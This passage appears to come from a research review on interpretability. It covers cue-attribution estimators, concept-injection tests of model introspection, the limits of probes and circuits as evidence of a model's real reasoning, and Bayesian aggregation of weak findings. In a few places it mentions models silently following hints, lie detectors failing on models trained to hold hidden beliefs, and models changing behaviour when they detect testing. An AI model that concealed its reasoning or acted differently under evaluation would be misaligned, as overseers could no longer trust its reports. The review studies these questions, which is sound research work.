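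Eftekharizadeh first patched the model's components one at a time and ranked them by their effect on the explanation, to test whether a few carried most of the cue's influence. In earlier work on Qwen3-1.7B with a more explicit cue, the method had worked well for the answer itself. The top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kinds from the same layers. For the explanation, the top 24 did 2.42 times as well as randomly chosen ones.

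That looks similar, but some components matter for producing any fluent text, and they will rank highly whether or not they carry the cue. Eftekharizadeh therefore required that, on a separate set of questions, the top components do at least twice as well as the matched random ones and the effect be at least twice its own spread. The ratios were 1.85 and 0.57, so the estimator met neither requirement.

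A second check cast doubt on the method more generally. When Eftekharizadeh scored the known pathway to the answer over the whole sequence instead of at one position, the pathway's advantage over random components fell from 2.85 to 1.28. One random component reproduced 104% of the full effect.

### Transport: from the answer to the explanation

For the next estimator, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the computation of the answer into the computation of the explanation and measured how far this moved the probabilities for the explanation's first token. This patch scored 0.194 on a scale where 1 is the movement caused by changing the expert's recommendation in the prompt.

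If the patch carries the expert's recommendation, a donor with a different recommendation should have a different effect. It scored 0.189. The two results can be split into a generic part, G, that any such donor would produce, and a part C that depends on the recommendation:

G = (0.194 + 0.189)/2 ≈ 0.192

C = (0.189 − 0.194)/2 ≈ −0.003

So almost the entire effect was generic. Eftekharizadeh traced it to a misalignment that placed activations from the cue's tokens onto tokens of the question. A new comparison used a neutral sentence of exactly the same length, in which the expert reached no conclusion. The difference between the two donors was now −0.0017 (95% confidence interval −0.041 to 0.022).

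A sham donor shows how easily the method can mislead. When the expert recommended an option that did not exist, the generic effect was about ten times as large as with the neutral comparison, but it did not depend on which option the expert had named. These figures come from only 40 questions on one model, and the interval does not rule out a real effect of about 2% on this scale.

### Recovery: a direction for the recommendation

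The third and main estimator was meant to find directions in the activations that represent the expert's recommendation. For each question, Eftekharizadeh subtracted the activation with one recommendation from the activation with another. Fitting these differences across many questions gives one vector per option. Subtracting A's vector from C's gives the direction from "the expert said A" to "the expert said C".

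On questions left out of the fitting, these vectors accounted for 94% to 97% of the squared differences between activations (R²). The recommendation is therefore clearly decodable. Eftekharizadeh points out that this is unsurprising, since the recommendation is written in the prompt and the chosen sites were in layers 2 and 3, where activations are still close to the input.

Eftekharizadeh then edited the activation at the token where the model gives its answer, either erasing its component along the direction or replacing that component with its value under the other recommendation. The controls were random directions that vary as real activations do, and directions fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the option labels. An edit passed if it had a measurable effect and a control reproduced less than half of that effect, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

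| Model | Rise in choosing X (points) | R² | Largest measurable effect (1 = changing the prompt) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 0.938 | none | Nothing for a control to reproduce |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 0.972 | 0.0001 (replacing) | Negligible, with unequal edit sizes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.955 | 0.0028 (erasing) | Scrambled labels reproduced most of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 0.941 | 0.0005 (replacing) | Passed, with unequal edit sizes |

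In Llama-3.2-3B, the most instructive case, erasing the direction had a larger effect than erasing a random one in all three repetitions, even though the random edits were nearly twice as large. But the scrambled directions, with edits about the same size as the real ones, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Many studies would have stopped at the random comparison and reported that the explanation uses the recommendation.

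The scrambled control may be stricter than it looks, because erasing a scrambled direction probably also removes some information about the recommendation. A scrambled direction is still a mixture of real differences between runs with different recommendations, and an R² of 0.95 means that those differences consist almost entirely of information about the recommendation. The control shows that the effect is not specific to the fitted direction, but it does not show that 61% to 76% of the effect had nothing to do with the expert. Eftekharizadeh also notes that scrambling changes which pairs of options occur together, and calls the comparison a stress test for this reason.

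### The fourth model passes

Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion when Eftekharizadeh replaced the part of the activation along the direction. The effect was 0.00047, with an interval from 0.00020 to 0.00075, and it passed against both controls in all three repetitions. The scrambled directions reproduced 16% to 23% of the effect.

However, the real edits were about three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones. This difference follows from the design, because the real direction points from one recommendation to the other, and exchanging the values along it moves the activation further than along any other direction. If an edit's effect is proportional to its size, scrambled edits as large as the real ones would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, which would probably have failed the test.

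A second confound affects all four models. The answer under discussion is always X, so changing the expert's recommendation from X to another option also makes the expert disagree with that answer instead of agreeing. The edit might have changed only whether the expert seemed to agree.

Eftekharizadeh fixed the criterion before seeing the test data, and so reports the pass unchanged alongside both problems. Results from the same model show why fixing it in advance matters. On a smaller set of questions used to settle the design, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 that appeared statistically reliable. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and indistinguishable from zero.

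### "Not established" and "absent"

Eftekharizadeh applies different rules to positive and negative results. A positive result supports the claim that the explanation depends on the cue only if it beats its control, the edits are of comparable size, and the comparison changes only the variable in question. A negative result supports only the conclusion that such a dependence is "not established" for the site, edit and measure tested.

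The difference arises because a single good experiment can reveal a route from the cue to the explanation, but a failed experiment rules out only the route it tested. The main edits here changed one direction at one token. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt when the model began its explanation, so attention could read it directly, bypassing the edited site. The model might also encode the recommendation nonlinearly or spread it over several positions. The edits were so small that they almost never changed a word of the explanation, so the conclusions rest on shifts in the probabilities of its first token.

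"Absent" would also conflict with the study's finding that changing the expert's recommendation in the prompt, with the answer held fixed, slightly changes those probabilities. Some information about the expert therefore affects the explanation, even if it is only whether the expert agrees with the answer. None of the three estimators has reliably located the hidden states that carry this information.

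## Introspective reports: when a model describes its own internal state

Eftekharizadeh put the expert's advice in the prompt, where a model could find it by rereading the text. In a stricter test, researchers insert something into the activations and leave the text unchanged. The model then cannot find the answer in the prompt, and the researchers know what a correct report would be.

### Concept injection

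Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test in late 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread." and subtracted the average activation for other words:

v(bread) = h(bread prompt) − average of h(prompts about other words)

Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey steered the model with this vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. Control runs used the same text without the vector. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly.

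At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 control runs. Some variants trained not to refuse requests often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. Models that had only been pretrained also gave many false alarms, and none detected injected thoughts at a higher rate than it gave false alarms.

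The effect nearly disappeared without an explanation of the set-up. When the question was just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested the model had recognised the injected concept.

### Four criteria

Lindsey credits a model with introspective awareness if its description of an internal state meets four criteria.

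- **Accuracy:** the description is correct.
- **Grounding:** it depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating something from its training.
- **Internality:** the influence does not pass through text the model has already written. A model that has mentioned bread in three sentences can infer from them that bread is on its mind.
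- **Metacognitive representation:** the description comes from an internal representation *of* the state and does not just translate the state into words.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers activate a pattern that makes a model more likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and complete the sentence with "love" without having registered anything about its own state. The swap that made Sonnet 4.5 name rugby instead of soccer shows that the answer is grounded, but a tendency to say "rugby" would also be enough to produce it.

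Injecting the concept "bread" can make a model say "bread" even if it has not detected the injection. Asking the model whether it detects an injected thought is meant to avoid this problem, because a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself produce a "yes". Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the metacognitive representation.

The injected vectors might still make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey therefore injected them during unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in affirmative answers. The model might also have claimed a detection because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. To test this, Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18%. The model detected random vectors less readily. It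 detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then it detected them in 9 of 100 trials.

Even in a successful trial, these experiments verify only that the model detected the injected concept and named it correctly. One reply also described an injected thought as "overly intense", which may have been an embellishment.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model normally answered that it was an accident. If Lindsey had added the bread vector to the activations *before* the inserted word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to answer that the word was intended, and it explained why bread had come to mind. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. The model's answer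 about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, but its explanation was made up.

### The heads that carry the report

Later work has partly traced how an injected vector leads to a report. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not draw on anything it had already written.

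| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10% accuracy. The reported accuracies are averages over six sets of labels, which obscures some bad failures. For example, when the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the runs that had none. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in a calibration round, so the accuracies would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random.

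They then patched attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. In the middle layers they found sets of 32 "gate heads", about 3% to 4% of the heads in each model. When they replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without injection, the model answered "none" more often. When they put the heads' outputs from a run with injection into a run without it, the model reported a position more often. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it named. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one token and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the model usually named the second token's position.

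*Mechanisms of introspective awareness* describes a similar two-stage process in Gemma 3 27B. Early features that respond to the injection suppress later ones that would otherwise produce the default answer, "no". This account relies on transcoders, which only approximate the model, and on a language model to judge the replies. Zou and colleagues used neither, so the agreement between the two studies is useful.

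This is good evidence for grounding and internality in the models tested, but it doesn't show what the gate heads respond to, which could be anything unusual in the activations.

### Injected or merely unusual

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model can give an accurate report without representing its own states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds some threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, and its report would depend causally on the activation, but nothing in the system would be monitoring the state as such. The system would lack what they call second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of another representation.

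In Lindsey's design, something is unusual only in the runs with an injection. Singh and colleagues separated the two with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but its activations are left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B first reproduced the pattern seen in Claude, with a fair number of detections and few false alarms, but they also frequently classified the gaslight runs as injections. When the models were given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and favoured the answer that its activations had changed, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

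The two-option version is a little unfair, because a model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread has no accurate option to choose. The three-option version is a better test, and both models failed it. But a model could correctly represent the content of its own states without identifying whether that content came from a prompt or a researcher. Singh and colleagues accept this. They conclude that success in Lindsey's task cannot establish introspection, but they do not conclude that the models lack it.

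The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Zou and colleagues count detecting an unusual internal state as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the state. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate monitoring process, which nobody has yet produced. A narrower question is whether these open models can tell an injection from a prompt, and so far the answer is no.

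Other work questions whether models detect injected concepts at all. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reruns concept injection on Llama 3.1 8B, and Zou and colleagues cite its finding that success on yes-or-no questions partly reflects a general shift towards "yes". This shift did not explain success on a harder version of the task with ten sentences. *Introspection or entropy* tests whether injection also raises the probability of "yes" on factual questions unrelated to the concept, and its author concludes that open models satisfy neither internality nor metacognitive representation. Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude and got the opposite result, so researchers need to run it on every model.

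*Latent Introspection* (2026) makes the best case that more than a shift towards answering "yes" is involved. The researchers injected a concept early in a conversation and asked about it later. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injections at first, and 39.9% when the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier hidden states. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, and answers to unrelated control questions shifted less. The researchers also recovered up to 1.66 of the 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) needed to identify which of nine concepts they had injected. A general sense that something was odd would not carry that information, but this doesn't show that the model represented the concept as a thought of its own.

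### Paired shams

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compares a model's reports about its own computation with and without an intervention. The software takes a question from an ordinary benchmark, alters an activation, an attention head or a feature, and asks the model whether its computation has changed. It then does a sham run, which repeats everything except the intervention, on the same question.

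Let H be the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and F the share of sham runs in which it does. For yes-or-no answers,

AUROC = ½ + (H − F)/2

A model that always says "yes" has H = F = 1 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Opus 4.1, with a 20% detection rate and no false alarms, would score 0.60 on this measure. In Ferrara's largest experiment the score was 0.5007, because the models reported a change only 0.14 percentage points more often when there was one than when there wasn't.

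That experiment had 11,216 pairs, but from only two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. A comparison of eight models, with 508 usable pairs in total, also averaged out at chance. Many replies did not follow the required format, and altered runs lost more replies this way than sham runs did. Counting these replies as "no change" put the models slightly below chance, so the tiny positive difference should not be taken as a detection.

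Two positive controls show that the information was available in the activations, although the ordinary models did not put it into their answers. Linear probes on the activations distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral. Probes on later layers made no errors on the held-out examples. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such changes, and it got all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs right in a test with directions that were not in its training data.

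Qwen's answer was "no change" in every scorable run, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of run with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such estimates, so it may be somewhat inflated.

Ferrara distinguishes three claims that are easily confused. Sensitivity means that an intervention changes the model's behaviour. Reportability means that the model's report carries information about the intervention. Second-order access, Ferrara's term, means that one part of the computation reads or summarises the state of another. A score above 0.5 would support reportability at most, because the altered state could have pushed the model directly towards certain words. A further control gives the visible text to an unaltered copy of the model, and anything the copy can infer from that text does not count as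 introspection.

These results contradict Lindsey's less directly than they seem to. Ferrara's interventions mostly erased or distorted something, so there was no concept for the model to recognise, and Opus 4.1 was also bad at noticing random vectors. Ferrara's models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) addresses the first of these differences by injecting states that have a meaning, namely pain. The injected state changed the model's behaviour, a probe could still decode it where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. Yet no way of asking produced more reports than the matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

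### Models that outsiders cannot test

The broadest reassessment is Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection*, published on 4 December 2026. It reruns existing versions of concept injection on a wide range of models and tests how much of their success other explanations can account for. The results are messy, and Shiller concludes that these other explanations generally undermine the case for introspection but don't settle the question.

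Many models deny having mental states as part of how they describe themselves, so such a model might answer "no" even if it had detected the injection. Lindsey saw a similar problem in older versions of Claude, which were reluctant to take part. Variants trained to avoid refusals did better. A low detection rate can therefore underestimate what a model is able to report.

Defenders of introspection can also reply that researchers are testing the wrong models. Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best in Lindsey's experiments, but nobody outside Anthropic can edit their activations, so Singh and colleagues could not test them. A failure in a model with 7 billion parameters is weak evidence about a much larger one, and the ability might well grow with scale. However, Lindsey found no strong link between capability and success among the other Claude models.

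This reply leaves open the possibility that Claude introspects, but it adds no evidence that Claude does. Llama 3.1 70B produced the same pattern of detections and false alarms and then failed to tell an injection from a prompt, so the pattern alone doesn't show that Claude introspects either. Shiller says it is up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different. That seems fair, since Anthropic could run the gaslight condition on its own models and publish the result.

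### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

Lindsey's criteria don't include a comparison with how well an outsider would do. Song, Lederman and colleagues make this comparison part of their definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. On their account, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They tested models on their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are picked, and found that a model can seem to introspect under a looser definition but fail this one. For example, if a model infers a high temperature from its own erratic sentences, anyone else who reads them can do the same.

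Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in earlier research by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model was given labelled examples and had to label new sentences. Each sentence's label depended on where the model's activations fell along some direction, and researchers interpreted the model's success as a sign that it could monitor its activations. But classifiers given only the sentences' input vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well or better. When Singh and colleagues chose a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common label.

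A task about conflicting beliefs gave the same result. Models read false claims, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and had to predict which of three levels described the internal strength of the answer they had originally learned. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A linear probe given only the input vectors for names like "France" and "Rome", with no sign that the prompt contained a false claim, was right 57% of the time.

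The evidence for introspection is stronger when models have been trained for the task. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and these models predicted it better than other models fine-tuned on the same facts about it. This suggests privileged access. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, though, a model could succeed by simulating what it would do, since it has the right weights and the other models do not. It would not need to monitor any of its internal states.

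### Training models to describe themselves

Developers can try to teach models to report their internal states if ordinary models rarely do so. In 2025 Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own internals. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites their finding that this takes significantly less data than training one model to explain another. This may be because a model already uses the representations it is describing, whereas another model must first learn to interpret them. The smaller data requirement would be a practical reason to prefer self-description, whether or not it counts as introspection.

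MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* contrasts this approach with verbalizers and other explainers trained separately from the model. Its author hopes that training can also make a model's behaviour conform to short explanations. Such training would make the model more predictable, but a match between explanation and behaviour afterwards would not show that the explanation had been true before.

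Trained reports can also be accurate even if the model inspects nothing when it makes them. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The controls ruled out inference from the prompt. But the researchers note that the models may have been recalling a fact about themselves stored during training, rather than observing how they made a particular choice.

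The same doubt applies to reports of character traits. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to make risky choices can describe themselves as inclined to take risks. The description could come from the disposition, or training could have changed the behaviour and the self-description separately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* therefore calls for mechanistic evidence that a report and the thing it describes share a causal process.

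A steering study from October 2026 found that self-reported and actual risk-taking moved along largely separate directions in the activations. An edit could therefore make a model call itself cautious while it still accepted much the same gambles. Asking the model about its appetite for risk would not reveal this, so anyone relying on the answer would also need to offer the model gambles and record its choices.

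## Why these kinds of evidence do not all show the model's real reasoning

In the Dallas run, a probe, a verbalizer, a substitution test and the model's own explanation could all point to Texas. It is tempting to treat them as four views of the same reasoning, but there is an argument against this with two premises. The first is that evidence shows the reasoning behind an answer only if it meets four requirements:

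- **Content:** the hidden state stands for what researchers say it stands for, such as Texas.
- **Reliance:** the ordinary run relied on that content to produce the answer.
- **Share:** the route through this state accounts for most of the result.
- **Fit:** the description matches the state's role better than rival descriptions do.

The second premise is that each kind of evidence alone establishes at most some of these. If both premises are true, researchers should not treat findings of different kinds as interchangeable.

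### Content, reliance, share and fit

Finding content in a model does not show that the model relies on it. Ghosh's truth probes tracked a persona's answers closely, yet removing the directions they used barely changed those answers. Conversely, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons that a model relies on even though nothing suggests that they hold the relevant content.

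Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B two-option questions about the capitals of countries and set 12 selected neurons to zero. The model's preference for the right option fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for new wordings and new questions. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they take on *other* capital questions, the preference hardly changed, because those values are nearly the same for every capital question. These neurons have to be active for the model to keep its full preference for the right option, but there is no sign that they distinguish one capital from another.

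Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a shortcut in the Dallas run. Replacing the Texas features with California features shows that the Texas features can change the answer, but it does not measure how much of the support for "Austin" comes from each route.

Fit is the easiest requirement to overlook. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by Nanda, considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might go from champagne to France and then from France to Paris. Or it might work out in parallel that the topic is something French and that the answer should be a capital, and combine the two. Swapping France for China could change the answer in either case, so the change alone doesn't show which route the model took. Nanda thinks the parallel route is unlikely for Claude, where swaps of intermediate steps take effect at earlier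 layers than swaps of answers, but his Qwen results do not rule it out.

The table shows roughly how far each kind of evidence can go if the experiment is a good one.

| Evidence | Content | Reliance | Share | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Partly | No | No | No |
| Readout into words | Partly | No | No | Suggests candidates |
| Substitution test | Partly | Partly, since the run is an edited one | Partly, if it also covers other routes | Partly, if rivals predict different answers |
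| Chain of thought, with edits to the text | No | For the text, not for a hidden state | Partly | Partly |
| Introspective report | Partly, after a known injection | No | No | No |

No row is complete, so the second premise holds for ordinary models, but a designer can avoid some of the gaps. In Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck model, the design determines that the model relies on the latent thoughts as a whole and how much they contribute to the result, so substitution tests need to show much less.

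The first premise is harder to meet than philosophers' conditions for representation, which concern whether a model has representations at all. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five such conditions: internal states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arose through a selection process, which in this case is training. They argue that language models satisfy all five. Even if they are right, that doesn't establish whether a representation of Texas produced "Austin" on a particular occasion, and none of the five conditions concerns how much a representation contributed to an output.

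### Several circuits for one behaviour

A more serious problem for the first premise is that "the model's real reasoning" may not refer to just one thing. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

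Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour on their own, and found 85. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving 45,543 readings in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with 100% interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several functions at once allowed fewer readings.

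Some of this variety would be harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit always has more than one interpretation, because an interpretation depends on the level of detail someone chooses. For example, "It looks up the state" and a longer account of how the lookup works can both be true. But Méloux and colleagues held the behaviour and the type of simplification fixed, and most of the explanations they counted contradict each other.

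Language models are very different from a six-neuron network, but greater size does not seem to remove the problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, those circuits also give the same answer.

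Yavuz looked for alternative sets of neurons that could each switch an answer in three real models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question was about *The Lion King*, with Simba as the intermediate step and Scar as the answer. When Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from a question that asks only for Simba, the model preferred "Simba". Such patches switched the answer to the intermediate step in 28 of 32 cases, and patching random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch the answer. This happened more often when the model had been less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. Because the runs were edited, they show that either subset can redirect the answer, but they don't show that the model normally uses both.

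How much this matters in practice depends on whether different circuits lead to different conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied thousands of combinations of published analysis settings to GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement like those a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires documentation of the general logic of high-risk systems. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

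Part of that disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by the region of the network they pointed to, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method's circuits therefore agree more often than random ones, but two careful analysts could still easily reach contradictory conclusions about the same model.

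In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Mahale's circuits barely agreed in function, probably because Mahale changed the method, while Makou and colleagues kept the method and changed the inputs. Different ways of ablating a component or scoring the result effectively measure different things about the model.

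*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons why several explanations can fit the same evidence. There may be too little evidence to choose between them, in which case it helps to restrict which explanations count. Or the network may really contain several routes, each sufficient by itself, in which case only more targeted interventions will help. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the matter, because many of the conflicting circuits in the XOR network are equally simple.

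The argument still holds, but the share requirement must change. If two routes each suffice for "Austin", neither accounts for most of the result, and removing either one may change nothing. The correct account then lists both routes. When the evidence can't separate rival descriptions, researchers should report every description that fits it. Even those who believe that each model implements one true algorithm should do this, because they can't claim to have found that algorithm until the evidence rules out the others.

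### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a different objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They think that researchers who search hidden states for beliefs, desires and intentions are working at the wrong level, and that claims about them must be grounded in how a model behaves across many situations.

Believing a claim differs from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer, for example, might accept a client's story for the length of a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. A truth probe can't distinguish the two, because either could guide the model's output, be consistent with its other states and appear on many topics.

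If a truth probe rates "the Sun circles the Earth" as true while the model plays the scholar of 1500, the model might believe the claim during the role-play or merely accept it for the sake of the role. To tell which, Friedman and Duede would vary the evidence and the stakes separately. If the claim disappears as soon as a practical decision depends on it, acceptance is the better description.

Geng and colleagues studied models' behavior without looking inside them. Models said, for instance, whether a government should ban single-use plastics, and then chose between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had read about the topic or argued over it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. That is useful to know for anyone who deploys them, whatever the state behind the shift should be called.

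This is a good objection to calling a probe's output a belief. It strengthens the fit requirement but does not replace the others. Varied questions might distinguish a model that works out "Austin" by way of Texas from one that has memorised it, but a model that does both at once would be hard to identify from its answers alone. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge the difficulty that a model's behaviour can change when it detects that it is being tested. They do not reject work on hidden states, but say it gives only part of the account, and not the largest part.

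### Proxies that work

Pragmatists accept the argument but deny that it matters much. They consider an explanation good enough if it helps people predict or control the model, even if rival explanations would do equally well. Méloux and colleagues discuss this as one possible response to their own results. They note that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues responded this way in the dispute over dormant pathways, saying that their method still allows prediction and control.

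The pragmatists are right for many purposes. For example, it would be a mistake to expect an alarm such as Dong and colleagues' probes for prompt injections to meet all four requirements.

But a claim that a method is useful also needs evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that an artefact can still score well on a benchmark of practical value if the benchmark has no comparison with, say, an untrained network. For example, a reader commenting on Nanda's review used the Jacobian lens to detect when a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 on new data and a baseline that only weighted the words in the transcript scored 0.690, a gap smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. The lens may well provide information that the transcript does not, but this test did not establish that.

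A proxy can also stop working when conditions change, as lie detectors did on models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. Knowing which state a model relies on would give some warning of this. The pragmatic reply therefore supports claims such as "this probe catches most attacks of these kinds", which are consistent with the argument, but it does not support the claim that a probe has shown why the agent obeyed.

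### People fail similar tests

People would do badly by these standards. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with plausible general theories about cause and effect, not by observing their own mental processes.

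The planted-hint test for language models has much the same design. If people fail such tests and asking each other for reasons still works well enough, the standard may be too strict.

A model's report can be worth considering even if it doesn't show the model's real reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their current sensations, plans and focus of attention, even if they are poor judges of what caused a choice. Similarly, a model's report could be informative about what the model represents but worthless as evidence of which representations it relied on. People's explanations also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as committing the speaker to act consistently later.

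The standard is appropriate for the claim that an explanation gives the real cause. The shoppers' confident denials were wrong, and it is part of the problem that most people would have said the same. In several of the studies, outsiders who only read about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants, so the participants' reports seemed to contain little that an outsider couldn't have guessed. Song and colleagues compare language models with a third party to test whether this is also true of the models' reports.

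There is also less reason to trust a model's account of its reasoning than a person's. People have long experience of when other people's accounts are reliable, and they have similar brains. A language model learned from human explanations, so it can produce a convincing one whether or not anything similar happened inside it.

### Do weak findings add up?

A single finding does not always have to meet all four requirements, because several weak findings can sometimes make a strong case together. A short calculation with Bayes' rule shows when they do.

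Suppose that before an experiment, researchers give a probability of 0.2 to the claim that the model has itself computed, at a certain site, that Dallas is in Texas. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. They train a probe that would output "Texas" 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so the likelihood ratio for that output is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the probe outputs "Texas", the odds rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5.

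Next, a verbalizer with the same rates also mentions Texas. If the two tools err independently, the odds become 1 × 4 = 4 and the probability rises to 0.8. But if the verbalizer only repeats whatever the probe found, its agreement was certain in advance, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

This kind of repetition can go unnoticed. Both tools receive an activation that may still hold the word "Dallas" from the prompt. The probe can learn to associate that name with the label "Texas". The verbalizer can reconstruct the name and add the state from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues' verbalizers could have answered many of their questions this way. Suppose that when the claim is false, the name is readable in 20% of cases, and both tools report Texas in those cases. When the claim is true, both report Texas in 80% of cases.

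| | Both report Texas if the claim is true | Both report Texas if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Shared error | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 |

Most real cases probably lie in between. If the verbalizer repeated 80% of the probe's correct reports but only half of its false alarms, its likelihood ratio would be 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the final probability would be about 0.62. If the name were always readable, both tools would report Texas whether or not the claim was true, so neither result would be evidence for the claim and the probability would stay at 0.2.

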